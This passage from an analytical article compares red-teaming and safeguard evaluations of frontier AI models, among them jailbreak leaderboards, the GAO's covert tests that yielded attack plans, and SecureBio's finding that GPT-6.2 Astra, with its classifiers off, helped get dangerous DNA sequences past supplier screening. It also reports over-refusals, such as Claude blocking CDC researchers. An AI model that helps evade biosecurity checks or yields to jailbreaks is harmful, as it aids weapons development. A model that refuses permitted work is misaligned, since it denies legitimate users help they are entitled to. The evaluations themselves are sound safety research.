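The combinations were fixed in advance, and FAR.AI left out attacks in which the attacker reads a refusal, changes the request and tries again. Attackers in Cisco's test could do this, and real attackers often do, so the result is weak evidence about adaptive conversations. Gleave thinks a determined expert could break the OpenAI and Anthropic models in a matter of weeks. Even so, after arguing the opposite for most of a decade, he now believes defenders have the advantage when someone wants detailed, harmful help over many turns, because the model has to understand the aim and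 keep cooperating without any monitor noticing. The leaderboard does not support this view, because it excluded the attacks that would test it.

Gemini and Grok resisted attacks much better on biology than on chemical, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats. Gleave thinks this is because developers started with biology and because the line between safe and dangerous questions is easier to draw there. If he is right, both companies knew how to build stronger safeguards but had not yet extended them to the other subjects.

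Some of the test questions stated a malicious purpose, while others asked only for the technical information. Without a jailbreak, the models refused practically all of the openly malicious questions. When testers used a jailbreak, they got answers to these questions almost as easily as to the neutral ones.

### Refusals weighed against useful answers

Neither Cisco's nor FAR.AI's headline figures account for excessive refusals. A model that declined every request would have an attack success rate of zero in Cisco's test and an unlimited price in FAR.AI's. Excessive refusals can considerably hinder honest users. Constantin reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. Gleave once asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, and the system treated this as a biology question and passed it to a weaker model.

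Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December that counts both answers to harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones as errors. The company, which compares AI models, combined four public evaluations with its own test of whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. The index pairs harmful requests with harmless ones from the same area, such as self-harm, child safety, offensive hacking or weapons. It leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right response depends more on judgment or context.

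The score is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers, with more weight on refusals. If refusals counted for two thirds, a model that refused everything would score 67 out of 100. A model that refused 95 per cent of harmful requests and answered 80 per cent of harmless ones would score 90, and so would a model that refused 85 per cent of harmful requests and answered every harmless one. A hospital and a children's app might reasonably prefer different models, so they would need to see the two rates separately.

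Artificial Analysis tested commercial models through their developers' own interfaces, so that the developers' filters applied. It ran open-weight models on its own machines without safety classifiers, because a motivated attacker would do the same. This is a sensible way to compare what an attacker can obtain, but it is less suitable for comparing how well companies train their models, because filters can give a commercial service a good score.

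Artificial Analysis separates refusals by the interface from refusals by the model. Imagine two services that each refuse 90 per cent of harmful requests. In the first, the interface's filters block 80 per cent and the model declines another 10 per cent. In the second, the model declines all 90 per cent. Their scores are identical, but an attacker who gets past the filters has a much easier task with the first.

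### GPT-6.2 Astra with its classifiers off

An OpenAI model came close to that situation shortly before its release. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, received early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compares versions with the same underlying model but different safeguards. One test measured whether the model, working as an agent, would help get dangerous genetic sequences past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders.

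With the full production safeguards on, the classifiers blocked every request to every version. With the biology classifiers off, the first version refused only 2.1 per cent of requests. Earlier OpenAI models that SecureBio tested in this way had refused all of them. In some cases, the new model replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and then helped with the rest of the task. SecureBio considered this safer than full compliance but warned that the same help could apply to a dangerous sequence.

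SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused everything even with the classifiers off. The public release followed on 17 November. A tester with access only to the finished product would have measured a 100 per cent refusal rate both before and after the repair. The model's failure to refuse on its own would have mattered if someone found a way around the classifiers, or if the company switched them off, as companies may do for trusted customers.

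Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models and runs public red-teaming competitions, publishes results for newer models. The safeguard benchmarks in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* use both single-turn and multi-turn attacks and give the chance that one attempt breaks the safeguards. In the results as of early December 2026, the figures for recent models were:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
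|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Gemini 4 Neon does not have the large gap between biology and chemistry that FAR.AI found in Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google may have strengthened the chemical safeguards in between, but the two tests also used different attacks and measures.

### A covert test of finished products

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok as the public uses them. Its staff prompted each service with one attack scenario. Two scenarios involved explosives and two involved the electrical grid. The investigators checked the resulting plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

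GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November, reports that all four services produced feasible plans in less than 12 hours each. The safeguards reacted every time by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts, but the investigators got around them with common techniques. The information was not new, but GAO was concerned that the services had assembled it within hours, when a person might have needed weeks or months.

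GAO's test is the most realistic in one respect, because people made repeated attempts against complete products, including their account measures. It is also the smallest, with only one scenario per service, which is too few to calculate a success rate. GAO identifies the services only as A to D. The investigators tested them before Anthropic released Fable 5 and its broader classifiers, so the finding doesn't apply directly to current models.

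### Why the results seem to disagree

The main differences in design are these:

| Test | Safeguards present | Attacker | What the result counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conley and Chang | The model's own, without product filters | Adapts during the conversation | Share of attacks that achieved their objective |
| *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* | Those the developers ship | Fixed combinations of known components | Cost of an attack that works on more than three quarters of a domain |
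| Artificial Analysis | Developer's interface for closed models, no classifiers for open ones | Fixed evaluations, one with adversarial techniques | Harmful requests refused and harmless ones answered |
| GAO | The public product | People who keep trying | Whether one feasible plan resulted |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from different definitions of success. Suppose an attack obtains answers to 40 per cent of the requests in a domain. Cisco would count this as a 40 per cent success rate. FAR.AI would record no universal jailbreak, because 40 per cent is below its threshold. GAO could count just one of those answers as a success. Definitions of "universal jailbreak" also differ. An attack that obtains answers to five out of eight questions would meet the majority standard of Anthropic's researchers but not FAR.AI's standard.

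Cisco's success rates are also per attack, with nearly five attacks per conversation. If each conversation pursued one goal and the attacks in it were independent, the 11.2 per cent rate for Opus 4.5 would mean that attackers achieved about 43 per cent of their goals. Attacks on the same goal tend to succeed or fail together, so the true share is probably lower.

Low rates per attempt can also mislead in the other direction. At GPT-6.2 Astra's biological rate of 2.9 per cent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success in 24 independent attempts. For Gemini 4 Neon, it would take 11 attempts. Like the repeated-tries explanation for multi-turn attacks, this calculation has the weakness of assuming that attempts are independent and equally good. In Gray Swan's competition from 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8 per cent of the messages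 broke a safeguard. People sent more than 1,200 messages each on average, so nearly everyone should have succeeded if that assumption held, but only 1,179 did. Some probably sent far fewer messages than others, but skill must account for part of the difference.

Gleave points out that a common academic way of judging attacks, which checks whether a reply opens by agreeing to help, no longer works for models trained to give safe completions. Such a model may agree and then supply only safety advice, which the method would count as a successful attack. FAR.AI's three-part scoring avoids this error by checking for substance. It also excludes replies in which the jailbreak has made the model too confused to be useful. That problem may be disappearing. Gleave cites an ETH Zurich study in which jailbreaks cut a model's accuracy by up to 92 per cent, but also newer Anthropic research that found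 almost no loss in the company's latest models.

Judging whether an attack succeeded depends on what counts as harm, which is disputed. Cisco's test covered violence, but also profanity, specialized advice and attempts to extract a system's hidden instructions. Those extraction attempts succeeded in 41 per cent of multi-turn attacks. A company can reasonably guard against such behaviour less strictly than against questions about nerve agents, so a high average success rate across all subjects does not imply weak safeguards against weapons. Publicly available information is harder to classify. Anthropic had dismissed Pliny's screenshots in June partly because the content was already public, whereas GAO considered public information dangerous once a model had turned it into a plan. Developers also disagree with one another. According to Gleave, one company told FAR.AI that fixing jailbreaks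 FAR.AI considered severe was not on its roadmap, while another treated the same kind of output as its highest priority.

OpenAI's models resisted attacks better than Google's in Cisco's multi-turn test, on FAR.AI's leaderboard and in Gray Swan's figures, although the three used different attacks, measures and generations of models. Grok was the weakest model in both tests that named it. Because these results agree, the rough order of the developers is more trustworthy than any single percentage. The agreement does not confirm small differences, such as those among the six models that Cisco's test could not separate.

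A model's behaviour can also change after its release, so two runs of the same test may differ. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports repeated runs of a 542-prompt biology benchmark. Experts sorted the prompts into the most dangerous topics, risky research that should be open to verified scientists, and biology that should be open to everyone. Most models' results barely changed between 6 October and 5 November, but in early November the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37 to 57 per cent.
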